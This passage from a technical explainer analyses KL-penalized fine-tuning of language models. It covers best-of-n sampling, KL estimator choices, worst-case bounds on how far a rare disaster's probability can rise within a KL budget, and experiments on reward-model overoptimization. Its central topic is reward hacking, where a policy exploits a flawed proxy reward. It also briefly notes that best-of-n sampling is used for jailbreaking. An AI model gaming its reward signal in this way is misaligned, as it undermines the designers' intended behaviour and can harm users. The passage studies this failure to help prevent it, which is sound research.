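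Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. In the exploit example, 16 samples contain the exploit 1.6% of the time and 1,000 samples contain it 63% of the time. These figures are the same whether the reward model scores the exploit 10 or 10,000. Under the KL penalty, the higher score would make the exploit far more likely.

The two methods can still lead to similar policies when rewards are bounded. Mroueh compared best-of-n at $n=e^K$ with the optimal policy under a budget of $K$ nats and proved an upper bound on the divergence between them. The bound contains a factor of $e^{-K/2}$, which shrinks as the budget grows. Another factor grows exponentially as the optimal policy's penalty coefficient falls relative to the range of rewards, so the guarantee is weak for light penalties.

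*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a method that connects the two. It draws $n$ replies from the reference and then picks one of them at random, with weights proportional to $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. The temperature $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the highest score always wins, which is ordinary best-of-n. When $\lambda$ is very large, all $n$ replies have the same chance, and the result is a plain sample from the reference. With $\lambda$ fixed and $n$ growing, the policy approaches $\pi^*$ for $\beta=\lambda$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that

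$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{n,\lambda})\le\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

where $\pi_{n,\lambda}$ is the soft best-of-n policy. At $\lambda=0.5$, 16 samples are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.09 nats. At $\lambda=0.1$, guaranteeing 0.1 nats takes about 55,000.

When the proxy is flawed, a poor approximation of $\pi^*$ may be better than $\pi^*$ itself. Soft best-of-n, like ordinary best-of-n, makes no reply more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With 16 samples and $\lambda=1$, the exploit appears 1.6% of the time, compared with 89% under the optimal policy for the same coefficient. As $n$ grows, the policy gets closer to that optimum and loses this protection.

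### How trained policies depart from the optimum

The formula describes the trained policy only if training finds every reply and weights it correctly. A real run learns only from the replies it samples. If replies were sampled from the reference policy, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about twice in the two million episodes that Ziegler and colleagues used, and a one-in-a-trillion exploit would almost certainly not appear. A trained policy can therefore be safer than $\pi^*$ if training never encountered the proxy's worst errors.

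Other departures are less desirable. Many recent runs use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gets more answers right on the first attempt but becomes less likely to find any right answer across many attempts. This is one form of mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few of the outputs it could produce.

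GX-Chen and colleagues showed that collapse can be the correct solution of the penalized problem. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes one reply about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally common under the reference. Perfect optimization would then produce almost only the highest-scoring replies. They propose changing the rewards so that every reply above a quality threshold is equally likely. Rare replies get a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer they are under the reference than a chosen common reply. In their experiments, this improved variety without lowering quality. With a flawed proxy, however, the bonus cancels the term that keeps rare exploits rare. An exploit that scores above the threshold becomes as common as the best ordinary reply, even if the reference produces it only once in a billion replies.

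Trained policies can also collapse even when the optimal policy would not. With a 0-or-1 reward, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ falls, and correct answers keep their relative frequencies. Dymetman argues that a network may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily memorize one correct answer. When $\beta$ is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs almost any loss of variety, so training favours memorization.

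Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last symbols matched, which made nine sequences correct. The policy's choice of last symbol could depend only on the middle one. At $\beta=0.2$ the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, while the ideal distribution would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy put 97% on a single sequence. He presented the general claim as a qualitative prediction, since it rests on what networks can easily represent. But he also saw collapse at small $\beta$ when the policy could represent the ideal distribution exactly.

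Because KL divergence is asymmetric, the penalty does little to prevent this kind of narrowing. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a policy can settle on a few "shortcut" patterns with only a small penalty if the reference already produces them. If the reference gave an exploit a tenth of the time, a policy could therefore give it every time at a distance of 2.3 nats, compared with 6.91 for the one-in-a-thousand exploit above.

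### Errors in estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible reply, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies two common estimates. The simpler one, K1, is $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ at each sampled token. The other, K3, is $\rho-1-\ln\rho$, where $\rho=\pi_0/\pi$, and varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right divergence on average when the samples come from the current policy. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and whether that gradient is right depends on where the programmer puts the estimate.

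Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting K1 directly into the loss function and differentiating with the samples held fixed gives a gradient that averages zero, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one and so the average change in log-probability over its own samples is zero. With this mistake, no value of $\beta$ creates an average pull towards the reference, even though the divergence in the training log is still correct.

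Shah and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with each arrangement and with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Several runs with K1 in the loss became unstable. With K3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward did better. For the Qwen model at $\beta=0.05$, its advantage averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. The reward in these runs was based on whether the answer was correct, so the scores show how each arrangement affects competence but not how it behaves with a flawed proxy.

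All four arrangements give wrong gradients when the samples come from an older version of the policy, as they do in large runs that generate replies while updating the network. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reweight the samples to correct for this.

K3 in the loss is the arrangement used by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Shah and colleagues showed that its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages the log-ratio over what the reference does instead of what the new policy does. This changes the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues give the best policy under a forward-KL penalty as

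$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. They also note that support is no longer safe: this penalty can allow replies that the reference never gives, if those replies score high enough.

The forward penalty preserves alternatives better than the usual penalty. If the reference uses a strategy 10% of the time, the usual penalty allows that share to reach 99% once the strategy's reward advantage over an alternative exceeds 6.8 times $\beta$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward penalty also permits this collapse, but its proof requires an advantage of 90 times $\beta$.

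The forward penalty is much weaker against a rare exploit. If the exploit in the earlier example depends on a single token, the formula applies directly and gives it a probability of 45% at $\beta=5$ and 78% at $\beta=2$, compared with 0.6% and 8% under the usual penalty. Forward KL rises as the policy makes ordinary replies less likely, and halving their probability adds about 0.69 nats however rare the replacement is under the reference policy. Someone who chose $\beta=5$ from the standard formula and then trained with K3 in the loss could get the exploit about 75 times as often as they had calculated.

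## How much harm can a given distance allow?

A designer can't predict what penalized training will do without knowing which replies the proxy scores wrongly, but can still calculate the most harm that any policy could do within a KL budget. This maximum depends only on the budget and on how the harm is distributed under the reference policy, so it applies to every proxy and training method.

### A bad event

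Suppose that a disastrous event, such as a program deleting a user's files, happens in a fraction $p$ of episodes under the reference policy and a fraction $q$ under the new policy, and that the new policy is at most $K$ nats from the reference.

Sort all possible episodes into two groups, disastrous and harmless. Merging outcomes into groups cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two-group distributions is also at most $K$:

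$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K$$

The left side is the sum of three parts: $q\ln(1/p)$, $(1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$, and $q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$. The second part is never negative, so we can drop it. The third is lowest at $q=1/2$, where it equals $-\ln 2$. What remains is $q\ln(1/p)-\ln 2\le K$, or

$$q\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If the reference policy causes the disaster once in a billion episodes, $\ln(1/p)$ is 20.72. With a budget of 10 nats, the optimized policy then causes it with probability at most $10.69/20.72$, or about 0.52.

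This bound is almost exact. A policy can raise the disaster's probability to $q$ without changing the relative probabilities of everything else, and its divergence then equals the left side of the first inequality. The highest possible $q$ is therefore the one that makes the left side equal to $K$. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find the worst case when an environment's transition probabilities are uncertain. The left side rises steadily from zero at $q=p$ to $\ln(1/p)$ at $q=1$, so the equation has exactly one solution above $p$ when $K$ is below $\ln(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-billion disaster and 10 nats, the solution is 0.516, which matches the simpler bound to three decimal places. When $K$ is $\ln(1/p)$ or more, a policy can cause the disaster every time and stay within the divergence limit.

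A disaster's rarity under the reference policy gives little protection. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, under a fixed KL budget, the highest probability a policy can give a rare action shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the action's probability under the reference. Making the disaster a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9 to the denominator. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a trillion to 39%, or even from $10^{-30}$ to 15%. Holding a one-in-a-billion disaster to 1% would require a budget of 0.15 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10.

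### Harm that varies in degree

Most harms vary in size, so we also need to know how far a budget lets the average harm rise. The answer follows from the formula for the best penalized policy. Let $h$ be the harm in an episode, put $h$ in the place of the proxy reward, and write $t$ for $1/\beta$. The highest penalized value that any policy can achieve is $\beta\ln Z$, so every policy within $K$ nats satisfies

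$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{t}\left(K+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{th}\right]\right)\qquad\text{for every } t>0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average under the new policy and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}$ the average under the reference. This is the entropy inequality, and the event bound is a special case. To derive it, let $h$ be 1 in a disaster and 0 otherwise, and choose $t=\ln(1+1/p)$. The average of $e^{th}$ under the reference is then $(1-p)+p(1+1/p)=2$, which gives $q\le(K+\ln 2)/\ln(1+1/p)$. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026), a set of lecture notes on systems of many interacting particles, states the event bound in this slightly tighter form.

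The inequality is useful only if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{th}]$ is finite for some $t$, which depends on how common extreme harm is under the reference. The simplest case is sub-Gaussian harm, whose extreme values become rare at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Exactly, harm with average $m$ under the reference is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ if

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{t(h-m)}\right]\le\frac{\sigma^2t^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } t$$

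Substituting this into the entropy inequality shows that the average harm rises by at most $K/t+\sigma^2t/2$. That expression is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

At 10 nats, average harm can rise by at most $4.5\sigma$, and quadrupling the distance to 40 nats doubles this limit to $8.9\sigma$. Mroueh proves that the bound limits both gains and losses in the reward of a fine-tuned language model. No better bound is possible from these assumptions, because if harm is normally distributed under the reference, a policy that shifts the whole distribution up by $4.5\sigma$ is 10 nats away.

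The standard deviation is far too small to use as $\sigma$ for a rare disaster. If the one-in-a-billion disaster scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the standard deviation is 0.00003. Multiplying that by 4.5 would put the disaster's probability below 0.00015, but a policy can raise it to 0.52. The smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is about 0.155, nearly 5,000 times the standard deviation, because the definition must also hold at large $t$, where the factor $e^{th}$ gives the disaster enormous weight. With this $\sigma$ the bound is 0.69, which is correct but looser than the event bound.

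Knowing only the range of possible harm doesn't help much either. If harm lies between 0 and $H$, it is always sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=H/2$, but the resulting bound reaches $H$ at 2 nats and gives no information beyond the known maximum at larger distances.

Mroueh also treats sub-gamma harm, for which the probability of extreme values can fall as slowly as in an exponential distribution. The bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK$, where $c$ is larger when that probability falls more slowly. If harm follows an exponential distribution with average 1 under the reference, both $\sigma$ and $c$ are 1. At 10 nats, the bound allows average harm to rise by 14.5, and the worst policy raises it by 12.6, almost three times the limit for normally distributed harm with the same standard deviation. If the probability of extreme harm falls more slowly than in any exponential distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{th}]$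 is infinite for every $t>0$ and the inequality gives no bound.

These formulas also apply when the harm is the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ under the reference, its average rises by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The change in true reward is therefore at least the proxy gain minus $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a distance of 10 nats, any policy that gains more than 2.24 points of proxy reward must have a higher true reward than the reference. This result resembles the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it uses ordinary KL and needs a stronger assumption about extreme errors.

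The same inequality limits the benefit of optimization, and the amount of training data limits it further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model in which the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $f$ of the replies admissible, and the policy learns about rewards from $M$ pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

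$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2fM)\}}$$

With 65,000 comparisons, the limit on gain stops rising once $K$ reaches 11.8 nats if every reply is admissible, or 7.2 nats if 1% are. The limit on harm keeps rising with $K$, so in this model a budget beyond that point permits more harm but no more gain. The exact figures probably don't carry over to real reward models, which can score a new reply by its resemblance to labelled ones, whereas in this model one reply's reward gives no information about another's.

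### The same KL with very different ratios

For long replies, best-of-$n$ with 60,000 samples also takes the policy about 10 nats from its reference, but it makes no reply more than 60,000 times as likely as before. If the reference produces a disastrous reply once in a billion times, the chance that the 60,000 samples include one is 0.00006, so best-of-60,000 cannot produce one more often than that, even if the reward model gives it the highest possible score. The worst policy at the same KL produces one with a probability of 0.52, about 8,600 times as often.

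The table gives the highest probability that a disaster can reach under each kind of limit.

| Probability under the reference | Any policy within 1 nat | Any policy within 10 nats | Best-of-60,000 (about 10 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 22% | 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 76% | 5.8% |
| One in a billion | 5.9% | 52% | 0.006% |
| One in a trillion | 4.3% | 39% | 0.000006% |

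KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a policy can have an enormous ratio on one outcome if its other ratios are small. The worst policy at 10 nats makes the one-in-a-billion disaster 516 million times as likely, a log-ratio of 20.1, so it produces the disaster about half the time. The rest of the time it behaves like the reference, with a log-ratio slightly below zero, which brings the average to 10. Best-of-60,000 can make no reply more than 60,000 times as likely, so no log-ratio can exceed $\ln 60{,}000$, or 11.0. The average can therefore reach 10 only if most of the policy's replies have log-ratios near that maximum, which requires a large set of high-scoring replies that are each much more likely than under the reference.

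At 10 nats, best-of-$n$ is also nearly as safe as any method can be by this measure. If the log-ratio averages 10, at least one ratio must be $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) or higher, so no method can reach 10 nats with a lower maximum.

A limit on KL alone is therefore weak protection against rare disasters. If a designer knows only that a policy is 10 nats from its reference, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference could still happen half the time under the policy. Knowing that the policy is best-of-60,000 rules this out. Other limits more directly restrict how much likelier the policy can make an action than the reference does. Russo proves that under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a policy can give a rare action shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the action's probability under the reference. A quantilizer, which samples from a top-scoring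 fraction of the reference's behaviour, limits the ratio of the two probabilities itself.

Best-of-$n$ protects only against outcomes much rarer than one in $n$, as the first row of the table shows. The protection is also guaranteed only when the sampling procedure itself is used. Beirami and colleagues mention several projects that train a new model to reproduce best-of-$n$ output. Such a model only approximates the procedure, so it could give a rare disaster more than $n$ times its reference probability.

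If best-of-$n$ selects replies with a flawed proxy, the replies with the worst true rewards can become up to $n$ times as common as under the reference policy. Mroueh calls best-of-$n$ safer than the reference because it never lowers the average score of the worst 1% of replies, or of any other worst fraction, but that result concerns the score used to select replies.

A cap on ratios also doesn't prevent ordinary losses. Russo gives an example with 100 options, of which 99 have volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. The reference policy chooses each option equally often, so no policy can make any option more than 100 times as likely. A simple way to try to improve it is to imitate only the choices from episodes whose reward exceeds a threshold. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable option, but a very high one favours volatile options that occasionally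 give extreme rewards, and the new policy then does worse than the reference.

### The worst policy and the trained policy

Both bounds describe the worst policy within the budget. Training usually finds a different policy, because it maximizes the proxy, not harm. The two policies coincide only if the proxy ranks outcomes in much the same order as harm does.

Optimizing a flawed proxy can come close to causing the most harm a given distance allows. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster one time in a billion, and the proxy scores that disaster far above everything else. The best policy within a hard KL limit of 10 nats then causes it nearly 52% of the time. A light enough KL penalty has the same effect. If the proxy gives the disaster an ordinary score, making it more common does not raise the expected proxy score, and a policy that moves towards better replies will usually make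 it rarer.

A disaster this rare may also never come up in training, which is somewhat reassuring. But training changes the policy, and each small change can make the next step towards the disaster more likely. The disaster's probability may therefore have risen above one in a billion by the time it appears in training.

A policy that caused a disaster half the time would also fail almost any test before release. A more realistic danger is a policy that raises the disaster's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference. A test of 10,000 replies would contain no disasters about 90% of the time. This ten-thousandfold increase in probability also adds only 0.00008 nats to the KL divergence.

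### Many uses of the same policy

The event bound applies to a single episode, but a widely deployed policy runs for millions of episodes. If each has a probability $q$ of disaster, $N$ episodes contain $Nq$ disasters on average, and the chance of at least one is at most $Nq$. Over a million episodes, the reference in the running example has a 0.1% chance of causing any disaster. Best-of-60,000 could cause 60 on average if the reward model favours the disaster, and the policy that moved only 0.00008 nats from the reference would cause about 10.

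Suppose the designer wants the chance of any disaster in a million uses to stay below 1%. The probability of disaster on each use must then be below one in 100 million, which is ten times the reference policy's rate. Best-of-10 guarantees this whatever the reward model prefers, at a distance of about 1.4 nats. To guarantee it for every possible policy, a KL budget would have to be about 0.000000014 nats, a hundred million times smaller. Nobody could check by sampling whether a policy stayed within a budget that small, so a KL budget cannot realistically provide this guarantee for a policy that is used many times.

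The calculation assumes ordinary use. A user who wants a harmful reply can ask for many replies and keep the most harmful, which is best-of-$n$ with the user's own preferences as the score. Beirami and colleagues cite two papers that use this method for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce output that its designers tried to prevent. With a thousand tries, such a user makes any rare reply up to a thousand times as likely, on top of any increase from training.

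### What the bounds require

Both bounds depend on facts about the reference that a designer may not know. The event bound requires $p$, and showing by testing that $p$ is very small takes a very large number of samples. After 130,000 samples from the reference without a disaster, a designer can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about one in 43,000. If $p$ is that high, a budget of 10 nats allows a policy that causes the disaster 95% of the time. To justify a smaller $p$, the designer needs an argument for why the reference would not cause the disaster. The argument must be about the reference model itself, because a model that imitates people may do things that people would not do.

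The $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound requires harm to be sub-Gaussian. Samples are poor evidence of this because the condition concerns values too extreme to appear in most of them. If harm is light-tailed but not sub-Gaussian, the looser sub-gamma bound is needed instead.

The distance $K$ must be the total over a whole episode. If a designer put a per-token distance of 0.01 nats into the event bound's exact equation, the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster would seem to be limited to 0.08%, when the correct limit for 1,000-token replies is 52%.

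Finally, the policy must operate in the same environment in which the designer measured $p$ and $K$. When both policies face the same prompts, users and software, the environment's probabilities cancel out of every ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the policies' choices. If the environment changes, they no longer cancel. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence is then the divergence between the old and new mixes of situations, plus the policies' divergence in each situation averaged over the new mix. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) applies this rule to an adversary who can change both the mix of environments and what happens within each.

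Suppose a policy diverges from its reference by 100 nats on one kind of prompt and matches it on all others. If these prompts make up 1% of the test prompts, the designer measures a distance of 1 nat. At that distance, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy would have at most a 5.9% chance under the optimized policy. But if these prompts make up half of those in actual use, the average divergence between the policies is 50 nats, and the change in the mix of prompts adds 1.61 nats. The total distance from the conditions in which the designer measured $p$ is then 51.6 nats, and the event bound allows the policy to cause the disaster every time.

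## How does true performance change with distance in experiments?

The bounds above don't predict how a policy will perform when someone optimizes an ordinary flawed proxy. Finding out requires measuring the true reward at many distances, which is too expensive to do with human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a large model's scores instead.

### The gold-model experiment

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier project and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true reward. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the reply with the higher gold reward counted as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 artificial comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded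 the gold reward along the way. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of one. A policy with an average gold reward below zero therefore does worse than its reference.

The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. Gao and colleagues described its path with two short formulas. Both use $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the reference:

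$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The constants differ between the two methods and between proxies.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had results for up to 1,000 samples, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It has an infinite slope at zero distance, which the researchers acknowledge is probably wrong, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

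Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also ran a version with 25% of the preference labels flipped, to roughly match how often human labellers disagree.

### When does a policy become worse than its reference?

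Overoptimization begins at the peak of the curve. For some distance beyond the peak, the policy still performs better than the reference, so the designer has only missed some of the possible gains. The policy does harm in the second sense, by performing worse than the reference, only once the curve falls below zero.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice as far in $d$ and four times as far in KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$ and returns to zero where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta$, which is $e$ times as far in $d$ and $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as far in KL. These multiples are the same for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a single table covers all the fitted curves.

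| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 10 | −368% | −48% |

Moderate mistakes about distance therefore lose little of the possible gain. Stopping a reinforcement learning run at twice the best KL loses 8% of it, and stopping at half the best KL loses 5%. If the gold reward peaked at 20 nats, it would not fall back to the reference policy's level until about 148 nats.

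With best-of-n, drawing enough samples to bring the gold reward back down to zero usually takes too much compute. If the gold reward peaks at 5 nats, the fitted curve returns to zero at 20 nats, which would take about 1.3 billion samples per reply. Within the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues covered, the curve can drop below zero only if it peaks before 2.5 nats, or about 32 samples, which would happen only with a poor proxy.

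The lower rows of the table are extrapolations and become unreliable at large distances. If gold scores are sub-Gaussian under the reference, the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound means the average gold score can fall at most in proportion to $d$. Both formulas eventually fall faster than that, so neither can hold for arbitrarily large $d$.

### Why the gold reward falls

Noise in the proxy does not by itself make the gold reward decline. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting replies for a high proxy score then selects equally for gold reward and for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and Gao and colleagues link it to a low $\alpha$.

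They attribute the fall itself, and hence most of the $\beta$ term, to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to prefer length without limit, and optimization will then produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Their calculation assumes that the noise is normal or bounded, and they allow that the fall could instead occur because it is neither.

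Coste and colleagues provide some independent evidence for the extremal account. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and optimized policies against the average of the five scores. During training, the variance among the five scores for the policy's replies almost tripled with clean labels and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with noisy ones. The policy was therefore moving towards replies whose scores were not determined by the shared training data.

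### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For both methods, $\beta$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the improvement came entirely from a later and gentler decline. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect in reinforcement learning because the position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the gold reward peaks at 55 nats. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats and makes it 26% higher.

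More comparisons also helped, once there were over about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

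The effect of distance depended heavily on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning moved much farther in KL than best-of-n before producing the same gain or decline in gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. One reason for the difference in KL is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, which adds distance without adding optimization. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too loose or unnecessarily strict for another.

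Retraining the reward model should also delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and training a fresh reward model on new labels before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances $d/k$ add up, the final gold reward is $\beta d\ln k$ higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Ackermann and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction in their summarization runs. Their method matched ordinary PPO until they first retrained the reward model, after 100,000 samples. Its reward then rose significantly, while PPO's stagnated.

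### Does a KL penalty improve the curve?

A penalty could help by stopping the policy before it goes too far or by producing a better policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues found only the first effect. When they trained policies with several penalty coefficients and plotted gold reward against KL, the curves overlapped, so they compared the penalty to early stopping.

At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as expected from the formula for the optimal penalized policy, which has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance. But it did not raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues guessed that penalized runs need many more training steps to cover the same distance, and that the policy might use these steps to exploit the proxy further. They are less confident in the finding that the penalty doesn't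 improve gold reward than in their other results. They saw it again in other environments, but also had some evidence that it disappears under different training settings.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, although training may then take more steps. Coste and colleagues did not compare policies at equal distances, but they measured how much performance is lost when a penalty alone is used to prevent the decline. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. When they instead gave each reply the lowest score from five reward models, or lowered its score when the models disagreed, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and hardly reduced performance. A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can therefore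 also prevent gains that would be safe to pursue with a better proxy.

True performance also seems to depend on the route that training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening a penalty during training. One replaces the reference with the current policy at intervals and keeps the coefficient $\beta$. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round converges, both lead to the same optimal policy, because each new reference multiplies the original probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. In practice, replacing the reference worked better. The paper attributes this to the new references keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate. If that is right, the distance and the theoretical optimum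 are not enough to predict the gold reward.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts the formula for the optimal penalized policy and treats $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the reward of reply $y$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the labellers' choices, which raises the log-ratio of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

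In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization happens even when there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

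This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. In the runs with loose limits, it often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined while KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. This is compatible with the weak effect of policy size in the gold-model experiment, because in DPO one network is both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

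The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't determine how steeply performance falls at larger distances. They also don't show when a model became worse than its reference, because the win rates compare the model with the summaries in the dataset.

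Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B relative to each other. If the reference gives them equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 50% fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and gives 98% to C, which nobody has judged. The loss has no direct penalty for moving probability to C, although DPO is derived from an objective that had one. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

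A designer would also have trouble noticing the decline from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implied rewards' accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. Correcting for the methods' tendency to produce longer answers changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies a partial remedy to DPO, weighting each comparison by how likely the current policy is to produce its replies. With a low $\beta$, its policies stopped moving at a $d$ of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and avoided the decline.

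### How much distance the data can support

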